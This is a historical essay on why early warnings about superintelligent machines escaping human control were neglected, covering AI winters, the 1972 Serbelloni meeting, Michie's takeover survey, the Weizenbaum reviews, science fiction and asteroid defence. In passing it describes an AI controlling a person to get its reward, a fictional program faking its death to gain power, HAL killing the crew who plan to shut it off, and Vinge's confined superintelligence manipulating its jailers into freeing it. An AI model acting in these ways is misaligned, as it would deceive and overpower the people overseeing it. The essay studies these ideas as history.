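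The AI community grew during the 1970s, although Lighthill's survey and cuts in the United States are usually said to have begun the first AI winter. British support did shrink, and around the same time the Mansfield Amendment limited what ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could fund. But Haigh found that the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

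Membership measures interest rather than research money, and Haigh accepts that the few laboratories that had relied on ARPA may have suffered. Their researchers wrote most of the memoirs, which helps explain the decade's gloomy reputation. But another AI researcher, Nils Nilsson, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Whatever happened at MIT and Stanford, the number of people who might have taken up the question of control was growing quickly during the winter that is supposed to have silenced them.

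### Expert systems and the winter of the late 1980s

Most of the money that poured into AI in the early 1980s went to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best-known one worked out the parts needed for each order of a Digital Equipment Corporation computer. It began with 480 rules, and the company boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Muehlhauser found that the excitement was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks, and few people were promising machines with human-level intelligence.

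Older researchers had seen such enthusiasm before. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described a worst case in which military projects fail, companies lose interest, nobody can get money for AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Some people called this an "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought it unlikely but wanted the field to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier that he could solve certain problems in ten years. He had not solved them, and now thought fifty years might not be enough.

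The panel was worried about disappointing its sponsors, but one speaker, the *Science* journalist Mitchell Waldrop, raised the public's fears. He urged researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" and argued that if physicists were expected to care about arms control, AI researchers should care about the effects of their own work. By "Frankenstein" he meant the fear of being replaced and losing one's job. He also mentioned surveillance and the feeling of being a cog in a vast machine, but did not mention machines that pursue the wrong purpose.

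McDermott's worst case largely came true. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace specialists needed new specialists to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems. The Defense Department gave up its flagship project, a self-driving vehicle, at the end of 1987. By 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Some researchers continued their work under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Haigh considers this slump, which lasted about two decades, the only real AI winter.

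### The test of timing

The warnings had met with indifference before any of this. Samuel rejected Wiener's argument in 1960, when Simon's ten-year predictions still had seven years to run, and Good published his paper in 1965, the year before ALPAC reported. The leading laboratories had plenty of money. During the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and it gave the money to researchers it trusted without formal competition or required results. Minsky or McCarthy could probably have paid for a student to study control if they had wanted to.

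Minsky had thought of the problem. In a 1966 article that Scientific American quotes, he wrote that programs able to improve themselves would set off "a rapid evolutionary process". He thought the arrival of intellectually superior beings would transform human life whether or not people could keep "some sort of control" of them, or even wanted to. He had reached Good's conclusion at the height of his optimism, but he mentioned control only in passing. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes the passage and says that hardly any studies of computers' social effects had considered the possibility. Darrach attributes a similar remark to Minsky in 1970, that "man's limited mind" might be unable to control such machines. The 1966 article makes it easier to believe that Minsky said this than that he made the three-to-eight-year forecast.

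Neither the AI winters nor the public failure of the forecasts can therefore have started the neglect. The weakness of existing programs did not reassure Simon or Minsky about the future either, because they expected to overcome it within a few decades. Anyone who believes that superhuman machines are that close has especially strong reason to study how to control them. Something else must explain why the optimists did not study this, such as the lack of a method or a belief that the machines would be harmless.

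The weakness of early programs better explains why people who doubted the optimists did not heed the warnings. Shannon gave it as his reason, and Pierce would presumably have agreed. Muehlhauser thinks Simon and Minsky never persuaded most of their contemporaries, so many officials and scientists probably saw no need for safeguards against machines that could not beat a child at chess.

Later events also count against funding as the main cause. The boom of the early 1980s brought AI more money than ever before but produced no visible research programme on control. Peter Turney's article on controlling superintelligent machines, Vernor Vinge's essay, and Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's call to arms all appeared during the slump, between 1991 and 1994, and Weld and Etzioni had government grants. These papers were too few to make a field, but there were more of them in the slump than in the boom.

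### What the credibility discount can explain

The failed forecasts may have helped to discourage discussion of the subject after about 1973. In a collection of 65 published predictions, Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power to the point where machines might match the brain. Muehlhauser warns that the sample is biased, because the people who assembled it mostly recorded what was easy to find, and he found several forecasts they had missed. Still, the histories of AI that he read agree that researchers became more careful about predictions during the 1970s.

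This caution would have discouraged warnings as well as promises. A researcher who warns that a machine may escape control usually has to say that machines may become very capable, and that claim had embarrassed the field. McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of crackpottery". Talk of ultraintelligent machines would have made this reputation worse, whether it was excited or frightened. A 1972 survey, in which 27% of British and American computer scientists expected human-level machines within twenty years, suggests that private expectations did not fall as far as public ones, so some people may have been discouraged from saying what they believed.

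After 1967, people had good reason to trust the forecasters' dates for the machine less, but a missed date was little evidence of what would happen if somebody eventually built it. People who dismissed the danger because Simon had been wrong about chess were confusing these two questions. Good's warning was the easiest to dismiss this way because he had attached dates to it. Turing had allowed a thousand years for the danger to arrive, and Wiener could make his point with an ordinary bottle factory, without forecasting superhuman machines.

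After 1973, Wiener's question about purpose did no better than Good's about ultraintelligence, which suggests that the credibility discount was not the main reason for the silence. If it had been, Wiener's version of the warning should have survived best. It should even have gained from the expert-systems boom, when companies began to let programs make recommendations from rules that might leave out something important.

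## What AI researchers said among themselves in the 1970s

In June 1972, ten men, most of whom worked on intelligent machines, met for five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, to discuss what such machines might do to humanity. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was the main target of the Lighthill report, organised the meeting, and John McCarthy spoke there. They were talking mainly to each other, so their papers are a test of whether researchers kept quiet about the danger to protect their grants. If they did, they should have sounded more worried at the villa than in print, and those with the most to lose should have been the most discreet.

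Four years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a book attacking AI research. Several leading AI researchers reviewed it, and their reviews show how the field treated a critic from its own ranks.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from Michie's papers and the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted it. Historians had almost overlooked the meeting. The philosopher Margaret Boden had mentioned it once and wrote that McCarthy refused to attend, but the foundation's records list him as an expert speaker.

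Michie mostly invited people from his own field. Cordell Green came from Stanford, J. Alan Robinson from Syracuse University and Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. Taylor had spent five years at ARPA, the agency that paid for much of American AI. The only participant from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie wanted as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. The villa's director counted her among the wives and Green left her out of his outline of the discussion, so nobody can tell what she contributed. The director thought that the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

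Michie's selection of papers included Good's monograph on the ultraintelligent machine and a new article by Weizenbaum on computers and society, but not Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*. Michie relied for the general theme on Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found the Edinburgh department and had since left. Gregory had argued that inventions often do harm in ways nobody is watching for. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also thought the most important questions about intelligent machines were moral ones, which nobody could settle by measuring outcomes.

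Green's outline shows that the group easily thought of dangers. People might lose their freedom as machines took over decisions, or lose control "through inability to understand complex systems". Autonomous networks that ran cities might disregard human values. Political megalomaniacs might use intelligent machines, democracies might become tyrannical through better techniques of surveillance and persuasion, and countries might engage in "cut-throat competition" over the technology. The city networks resemble Wiener's bottle factory, because they would pursue something other than what the residents wanted. The megalomaniac's machine is a different kind of danger, because it would do exactly what he asked.

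The group also suggested that governments monitor access to large databases to keep them from megalomaniacs. To guard against the loss of control, it proposed research on "program-understanding-programs" and "system-understanding-systems", presumably so that people could use one piece of software to follow what another was doing. An AI researcher could have started on this in 1972, although nobody knew how far it would get. According to Powell, the participants largely refused to consider whether any of these dangers was a reason to limit their own research.

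At the end, all ten signed a short conclusion. They agreed that computers and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences, but thought that the field needed more time to develop machine intelligence "to any significant degree". These well-placed people had heard a loss-of-control warning, accepted that it described a real possibility and named a line of research, but they did not commit themselves to any further work.

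### How the agenda changed

Michie originally planned a gloomier meeting. In April 1971 he told the foundation that he wanted to address "some very startling social repercussions", and his summary listed only threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's intellectual self-image. He meant to call the event "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but it became "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and participants were to consider both good and bad applications. Green's outline gave roughly equal space to each. The hoped-for benefits included computer aids for artists and composers, a richer mental life for ordinary citizens, and a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science.

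Between the two versions, Michie learned that Lighthill's survey would probably reduce his funding. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it", and he tried to put Lighthill in touch with American researchers who might change his mind. Powell thinks the threat may have led Michie to give more space to benefits in the second version. This is plausible, since showing that his work was useful could help him defend his grant.

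The evidence that pressure on Michie's funding made the meeting more cheerful is mainly the timing. Powell also notes that government money for basic research was becoming scarce in both Britain and the United States, which would have encouraged anyone to talk about applications. And there is no sign that the pressure made anybody quieter about machines escaping control. Michie's summary of April 1971 did not mention the subject, although his list ended with "etc", but Green's outline of 1972 included it twice.

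### Why McCarthy wanted to wait

McCarthy had a different reason for delay, unrelated to Lighthill. In his prepared remarks for the meeting, which Powell quotes, he predicted that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". He thought one of the first things to ask an intelligent program would be what would happen if people used it in various ways, so decisions about such machines could wait until researchers knew how to build one.

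Like Good's proviso of 1965, this plan works only if people can already trust the machine's answers. McCarthy at least explained why he expected to trust them. He thought a machine would not want freedom or power unless somebody deliberately programmed human motives into it, and that researchers would most likely succeed by first understanding what intelligence is.

McCarthy saw one dangerous alternative, a system that kept improving itself in ways its makers did not understand. He pointed out that a machine designed to get a person to press its reward button might find it easier to control the person than to please them. This warning about loss of control is more exact than anything in Good's monograph because it identifies how the machine's goal would go wrong. McCarthy set it aside because the existing attempts at such systems were too primitive to hurt anyone.

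Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early for speculation "disingenuous", since the people who made it were making forecasts themselves. This seems too harsh on McCarthy. The phrase "too early to speculate" comes from Boden, whose account of the meeting was wrong about McCarthy's attendance, so the wording may not be his. He held that it was too early to make policy, and someone can believe that while speculating freely about the machines. He gave Michie his reasons privately, along with his doubts about whether the meeting was worth holding, and by 1974 he was writing much the same for general readers.

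But McCarthy's position had a flaw. He thought human-level AI might take five hundred years or only five, and if five years was a serious possibility, waiting was risky. He also does not seem to have considered what would happen if the self-improving kind of machine came first.

### Michie's survey

Michie gave his guests the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked them when machines would approximate adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, whether human culture would gain or atrophy as a result, and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'". He put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, and reported some of the answers in *Nature* the following February (Michie 1973, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*).

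Muehlhauser's fuller figures show that the field had no agreed timetable. Of the respondents, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. They were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky had been. Grace (2015) remarked in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of their predictions had not yet been proved wrong.

About half of the working computer scientists who answered the question saw a serious risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Most of these called the risk "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". The others thought it "negligible". Most respondents also expected the machines to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

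As AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out, Michie's article contains little about his method, and he did not report how many people skipped the question on takeover. People who took the idea seriously may have been the most likely to answer that question. The word "ultimate" also set no time limit, so a respondent who expected human-level machines after 2022 could call the risk substantial and still consider it a problem for the next generation. Michie did not publish how answers on timing related to answers on takeover. If they were unrelated, about one respondent in seven, or nine or ten of the 67, would have expected the machines within twenty years and considered the risk substantial or worse.

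Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers found the danger absurd. It also doesn't fit a conspiracy of silence, because the results appeared in one of the most widely read scientific journals in the world. Michie gave the takeover question one sentence and didn't comment on the answers, which seem to have attracted little attention. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on when human-level AI would arrive until 2005.

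### Michie tries again

Michie told readers of *Nature* that the meeting was an early stage of a study he expected to last several years. He asked for £4,000 to spend two years on it, with the same group as advisers and extra witnesses on education and politics, subjects he admitted the group had treated "superficially". Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others.

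Michie tried to bring the group together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find the money or the participants. His letters to Balfour show his frustration. He began to look outside the field for what he called "broadening influences", and invited Michael Hurst, a fellow in history and politics at an Oxford college, and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad. He also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh with a section on the social side of AI. The section's only preliminary reading was a paper that forecast AI's effects by polling researchers.

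Others were still publishing on the subject, though few worked in AI laboratories. *Social implications of intelligent machines* (Boden, 1977) discussed precautions that programmers might take when writing and presenting their programs. Its list of familiar worries (privacy, unemployment, military misuse and the centralization of political power, among others) is a fair guide to what most people then meant by the dangers of computers.

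### Weizenbaum's book

Weizenbaum was well known for ELIZA, a program from the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed remarks into questions. Some people responded to it as if it understood them, which disturbed him so much that he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He called the leaders of AI the "artificial intelligentsia".

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum explained that his main point, so far as he had only one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics. His second point was that nobody should program a computer for certain tasks, and his leading example was psychotherapy. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, and he compared such a cure to a lobotomy, which also removes symptoms. He was not warning that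 machines would take over. He also objected to speech recognition research, which its military sponsor saw as a step towards an automated battlefield and which he expected governments to use for listening to telephone calls.

In all these cases the machine does what its owner wants. Yet Weizenbaum accepted the premise that made Good's argument alarming, which Samuel and Dreyfus had resisted in different ways. He wrote that he could see no way "to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might reach in principle, but that its intelligence would always be "alien" to people's where some human affairs were concerned, because it could not have grown up as a person does. The idea of a machine with unlimited intelligence and no human experience leads easily to the idea of one that pursues ends nobody intended. Weizenbaum argued only that a machine without human experience should not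 be a judge or a therapist.

His remedy went further than anything the Serbelloni group had considered. He wanted his colleagues not to write certain programs, a restriction like the one molecular biologists had accepted two years earlier for some gene-splicing experiments.

### The reviewers

McCarthy was furious. He read the book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, though Weizenbaum denied making that claim. McCarthy also traced the book's positions to the politics of the "new left" and warned outsiders that a struggle over jobs at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum called the suggestion about jobs "bizarre and absurd" and compared the "new left" label to the older insults "pinko" and "commie". McCarthy's view of computer psychiatry was much the same as it had been at Serbelloni. He thought that no program could yet do the job, and that when one could, people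 should weigh its costs and benefits instead of calling it obscene.

Michie had given Weizenbaum's earlier article to the Serbelloni group, but his review was hostile too. He believed science and technology were on balance forces for good, and he wrote of "Weizenbaum's demagogy". Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was milder. Buchanan thought even readers who already knew about computers could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria".

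Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, had helped to create DENDRAL, a program that identified organic compounds from laboratory measurements, and he knew both AI and the arguments then going on in biology. In his reply to Weizenbaum, Lederberg (1976) agreed that people should not hand moral decisions to machines, but did not share Weizenbaum's confidence that anyone could tell in advance which inventions were dangerous. For example, a machine that understood speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words.

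Lederberg then came closer to the control question than Weizenbaum had. He wanted researchers to let programs evolve, because he doubted that people could write programs for the hardest problems line by line. He recognised that an evolved program might solve problems without anybody understanding how. He wrote that people should not trust such a program just because they thought they had designed it cleverly, and that it would be "another experiment, to be validated only by experience." McCarthy had considered self-improving systems dangerous for much the same reason, but Lederberg recommended them and did not discuss what to do if the experiment went badly.

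Hardly anybody outside a small circle could have read Lederberg's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Lederberg recorded in a note on a later copy that *The New York Times Book Review* had asked for the piece and accepted it but, as far as he knew, never printed it. If an editor suppressed anything in this dispute, it was this review, which criticized Weizenbaum.

Weizenbaum had plenty of chances to answer. A newsletter for AI researchers published his response to McCarthy, and Stanford's computer scientists invited him to comment on the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan when they decided to issue all three together. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that Lederberg seemed to have revised his review partly in response to earlier comments, and that McCarthy was unwilling to change his. He thought Buchanan's review was thoughtful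 enough to deserve a careful reply, but he had no time to write one.

After *Physics Today* printed a version of McCarthy's review, the physicist Greenberger (1977) complained of a conflict of interest. In *Book-review complaint*, he wrote that asking a target of the book to judge it was like "letting the wolf tend the sheep". His objection was reasonable, and it also applies to Lederberg and Buchanan, who had both worked on DENDRAL. But the magazine printed his letter, and he noted that the book had received excellent reviews elsewhere. Noam Chomsky and the historian of technology Lewis Mumford both recommended it.

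### Suppression, postponement or disagreement

One piece of evidence does fit the incentives explanation, which predicts that the private record will be more pessimistic than the public one. Green's unpublished outline contains at least six dangers, but Michie described only one in *Nature*, followed by a longer list of benefits. But the one he described was that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that people could no longer fully understand or control. Most of the dangers he left out were political, such as megalomaniacs and cut-throat competition between countries. He may have left them out for lack of space, since the passage comes at the end of a long technical article.

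At least one person in the field may also have been afraid to speak openly, but accounts conflict. Weizenbaum's book quotes an internal memorandum without naming its author, and Weizenbaum explained that the author had agreed to be quoted only on condition of anonymity. McCarthy believed that the author was Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, and that Weizenbaum had merely announced that he would quote the memorandum without a name.

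The main difficulty for the explanation that fear of funders kept people quiet is that Michie spoke up, although nobody's funding was in more danger than his. Lighthill's survey, then still unpublished, is the first reference in his *Nature* article, yet he published the takeover figures in that article and spent years trying to continue the discussion. McCarthy and Balfour had less to fear but were more reluctant. McCarthy, whom Lighthill could not harm, thought the discussion a poor use of time, and Balfour, who had no research grant to protect, doubted whether "the time is yet right".

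Self-interest could even have encouraged researchers to give warnings. Programs that explain other programs were a respectable AI topic, and a researcher who warned that cities would soon depend on incomprehensible software could have asked for a grant to make it comprehensible. Defence agencies already paid for work on proving programs correct. Few researchers tried this, which suggests that most did not find the danger pressing or did not think they could make progress on it, rather than that they were afraid to mention it.

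Incentives may still have mattered without anyone needing to silence Michie. His colleagues had papers to write and laboratories to run, and a second trip to discuss social implications would have helped them with neither. An ordinary reward system can lead researchers to neglect such a subject even if none of them holds a view about it. It would have the same effect on any question that brought no publications, however safe it was to discuss.

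The group at Villa Serbelloni postponed, rather than suppressed, the question of who would control an intelligent machine, but its members did not agree on what stage of progress would be the time to take it up again. McCarthy was willing to wait because he honestly believed that understanding would come before danger. He and Weizenbaum disagreed openly, and often rudely, about human dignity and the authority of science. They agreed that there was no known limit to how intelligent a machine might become, so they could have argued about who would control it, but neither raised the question in their exchange.

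## Science fiction and scientific respectability

By the time McCarthy and Weizenbaum quarrelled in 1976, the world's most famous runaway machine was the fictional computer HAL 9000, from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL runs a spaceship and kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it. The association between runaway machines and HAL has lasted. When the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) introduced superintelligence in a lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he went straight from Good and Turing to HAL.

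If the stigma of science fiction explains the neglect, scientists should have cited that stigma when they dismissed the warnings, and they should have avoided novelists and film-makers. Other dangers popular with novelists should also have been neglected.

### Signs of embarrassment

McDermott came closest to admitting that AI researchers worried about looking foolish. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the source of his remark about crackpottery, he placed AI "on the border of respectability". He said that his colleagues answered their critics by "folding the cloak of Science about us", while in private they were proud of exploring weird ideas. Researchers this protective of their image had a motive to avoid talk of machines taking over. But McDermott was discussing the reputation of AI as a whole. He spent much of the paper scolding colleagues for giving simple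 routines grand names such as "UNDERSTAND", so he was embarrassed mostly by the field's own claims.

Other dismissals are equally indirect. Muehlhauser quotes the unreliable 1970 *Life* article as reporting that many computer scientists considered talk of computer autonomy "cybernetic hoopla". Daniel Bell's remark about science fiction was about factories without workers. Bolter (1984) complained in the journal *Daedalus* that many laymen thought computers could already understand speech, drive a car or design "their own even more talented offspring". He was right that no program could do these things, but a reader could easily have concluded that the idea of machines designing better machines, the core of Good's argument, was just another popular mistake.

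The clearest example is the recent Oxford University Press post that calls Turing's warnings satire and complains that "horror fictions" are drowning out sensible voices on AI. The post does give a reason, that the danger is too distant to plan for. It argues that nobody calls space travel a catastrophic risk just because future astronauts might bring back incurable diseases from distant solar systems. Yet in the summer of 1969, just after the release of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly microbe from space, NASA kept the first astronauts to return from the Moon in quarantine for about three weeks in case they had brought back germs.

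This is little evidence for half a century, although researchers who drop an idea for fear of ridicule seldom record their reason.

Cybernetics is a better example of damage by association. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ronald Kline argues in his history of the field that its links with science fiction and the counterculture made some scholars think less of it and hurt its bid for academic legitimacy. L. Ron Hubbard had built Scientology on cybernetic ideas, and by the end of the 1960s they had entered the psychedelic culture of the San Francisco Bay Area. Kline also thinks cybernetics suffered from its own success, because words such as "feedback" passed into everyday speech and were no longer tied to a particular field.

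The counterculture that took up cybernetics was often friendly to machines. In a 1967 poem, Richard Brautigan imagined a "cybernetic meadow" where mammals and computers live in harmony, though some readers take the poem as ironic. A scholar who disliked such writing was objecting to its vagueness and enthusiasm, and may never have thought about Wiener's warning. The counterculture also arrived too late to explain why Arthur Samuel rejected that warning in 1960.

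### The advisers to *2001*

Fear of looking foolish did not stop Minsky and Good from advising Kubrick. Minsky described his part in an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. Kubrick first came to ask how good computer graphics were, and eventually had artists draw the ship's computer displays by hand. He also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so Minsky knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. In the interview, Minsky mentions no conversation about danger.

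Good's contribution is harder to establish. Virginia Tech, where he taught from 1967, says only that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. The IEEE Computer Society notes that Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Kubrick, used Good's and Minsky's names to explain how HAL could think. Clarke's readers therefore met Good as an authority on building such a machine, three years after he had asked how to keep one docile.

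The film did no visible harm to either man's career. Minsky won the Turing Award in 1969, and Virginia Tech later made Good a University Distinguished Professor. But both had strong reputations before they met Kubrick, and a graduate student might have risked more by working with him.

The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* brought the warning to millions of people but also made it easier to dismiss. It showed HAL as a soft-voiced murderer, and Samuel had already argued that machines have no will. Clarke's novel is closer to Wiener's warning. In the novel, HAL breaks down because its makers have ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicts with its basic function of giving accurate information. Viewers who had only seen the film could easily miss that the fault lay in HAL's instructions.

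### Warnings among the novels

Novelists were ahead of engineers in working out some of the ways a machine might escape control. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), which lukeprog includes in his timeline, machines follow an order "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" so thoroughly that they interfere with every part of life and lobotomize people who resist. Wiener soon made the same point about literal obedience. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program fakes its own death to gather power in secret, a kind of deception that safety researchers analysed only decades later.

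Minsky published one of his plainest warnings as the afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. According to the radio series *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, he expected people to tell machines what they wanted and let the machines do the programming. He considered this dangerous because people rarely know exactly what they want and are bad at putting it into words. He thought "the ultimate risk" would come when people designed programs that make themselves "grow increasingly powerful". He also took his illustrations from fiction, including HAL.

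Minsky probably discussed the danger in the afterword to a science fiction book in 1984 because he liked writing about it there, not because stigma kept the subject out of journals. He had raised the risk of losing control of machines in *Scientific American* in 1966, and by 1984 he was eminent enough to publish almost anywhere. He also liked science fiction, and in 2014 he told an interviewer for the BBVA Foundation that the film industry "did very well in anticipating" how AI would develop. But the afterword was a poor way to reach engineers, who would not have found it among the papers they read for work.

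*Omni*, a glossy magazine that mixed science with fiction, had a similar effect, since its readers saw the warning alongside claims that most scientists thought were nonsense. Good discussed ultraintelligent machines there in 1979, in an interview that also covered precognition and extraterrestrials. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a piece in the January 1983 issue as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

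### Vinge's talk at NASA

Ten years later Vinge, who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, found a more official audience. In March 1993 he and Hans Moravec were two of the four keynote speakers at a symposium at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio. The organisers wrote in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), that they wanted to encourage the thinking needed to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years".

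In *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge wrote that the human era would probably end soon. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He thought science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel its effects, because they had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead and now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon.

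Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway process but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described, Vinge wrote, would not be a tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines physically or binding them with rules. Vinge responded to the idea of confinement by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. The prisoner would experience about 2,700 years during each of their days, and over enough time he could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He thought a ban would fail for the same reason, since it would only ensure that somebody else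 got the machines first.

NASA was willing to hear from a novelist, at least at a meeting where it wanted speculation. But Vinge gave officials little they could do about the danger. He recommended several projects, including closer partnerships between people and computers, which he thought might lead to superhuman intelligence more easily than AI would. An agency that agreed with him could have responded by speeding up the development of superhuman intelligence, much as a reader of Good could have in 1965. A slightly changed version of the talk then appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, a descendant of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which had helped bring cybernetics to the counterculture.

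Weld and Etzioni, who named their paper of the following year after Asimov's First Law, also had government grants, so an association with fiction evidently did not prevent researchers from getting federal money.

### Asteroids

NASA was also dealing with another danger found in novels and films, asteroids that might hit the Earth. Fourteen months before Vinge's talk, it had completed a plan to search for them. The planners called it the Spaceguard Survey, after a similar project in Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. Films had used the theme since at least *The Day the Sky Exploded* (1958), as *Why is sci-fi so obsessed with asteroid impact disasters* (2021) points out.

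Early warnings about asteroids fared little better than Wiener's. In 1941, the astronomer Fletcher Watson estimated how often asteroids strike the Earth, based on the first three that astronomers had seen approach it. Ralph Baldwin argued in a 1949 book on the Moon that nothing guaranteed the impacts were over. Yet according to SpaceDaily, by 1972 astronomers knew of only 13 objects that crossed the Earth's orbit, and the first dedicated search began a year later.

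People also laughed when astronomers said that near-Earth objects could be dangerous. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on these objects, recalled "the giggle factor" in an interview quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013): "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" A 1994 book chapter quoted in Cosmic Tusk's *Random Tusks* used the same phrase for what scientists had to overcome to get government funding. The joke Yeomans remembered was about the lack of a recent impact, not about films.

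In 1980, a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth when the dinosaurs died out. The team had measured iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, in thin layers of clay from that time. A layer in Denmark held about 160 times the normal amount. The team estimated how much iridium had fallen over the whole Earth and used that to calculate that the asteroid was roughly 10 kilometres across. Spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002) notes that they had no crater to show. Geologists identified one in Mexico, about 180 kilometres wide, around 1991.

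That year Congress asked NASA to study the danger, largely because of Congressman George Brown, who took a personal interest in it, according to David Morrison, the study's chair. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, published in January 1992, reported that about 2,000 asteroids more than a kilometre across crossed the Earth's orbit, and that astronomers had found fewer than 10% of them. At the current rate, finding nearly all the rest would take several centuries. Six new telescopes, costing about $50 million with their equipment and roughly $10 million a year to run, could find 91% of the dangerous ones in 25 years. Most likely, none would hit the Earth in the next century.

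Morrison told Congress in 2002 that ten years earlier there had been "very little recognition or support" outside the committee he was addressing (SpaceRef, 2002). Between 16 and 22 July 1994, more than 20 fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter, leaving marks about the size of the Earth. Heidi Hammel, who led the Hubble telescope's visible-light observations, called it "a sort of punch in the gut" in SpaceWar's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense*. Brown's committee asked NASA for a plan to find 90% of the objects larger than a kilometre within ten years.

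NASA committed itself to that goal at a House hearing on 21 May 1998, according to *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on smal asteroids*. The disaster film *Deep Impact* had opened less than two weeks earlier, and *Armageddon* followed in July. This timing suggests that popular fiction about a subject does not necessarily make officials avoid it. By 2002 astronomers had found more than 600 of the large asteroids. They have now found almost all the large ones, and none is a threat, according to Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world from killer asteroids*. In 2016 NASA made defence against asteroids and comets a permanent responsibility, which puts the warning at the fourth level of response, lasting institutions.

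### Why the laughter stopped

Physical evidence did the most to end the ridicule of warnings about impacts from space. After 1980, an astronomer who was asked when an impact had last happened could cite the extinction of the dinosaurs, and after July 1994 could also cite the comet that hit Jupiter. Congress had asked for the study three years before that collision, so the collision sped up a response that had already begun.

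Astronomers could also estimate the risk from asteroids. At the 1998 hearing, a congressman put the chance of dying in an asteroid impact at 1 in 20,000, the same as the chance of dying in a plane crash. This figure follows if a large impact happens every 400,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity. Each person's risk is then 1 in 1.6 million per year, or 1 in 20,000 over an 80-year life. The assumptions are rough, but officials could compare the result with other risks and see how much each newly found asteroid reduced it.

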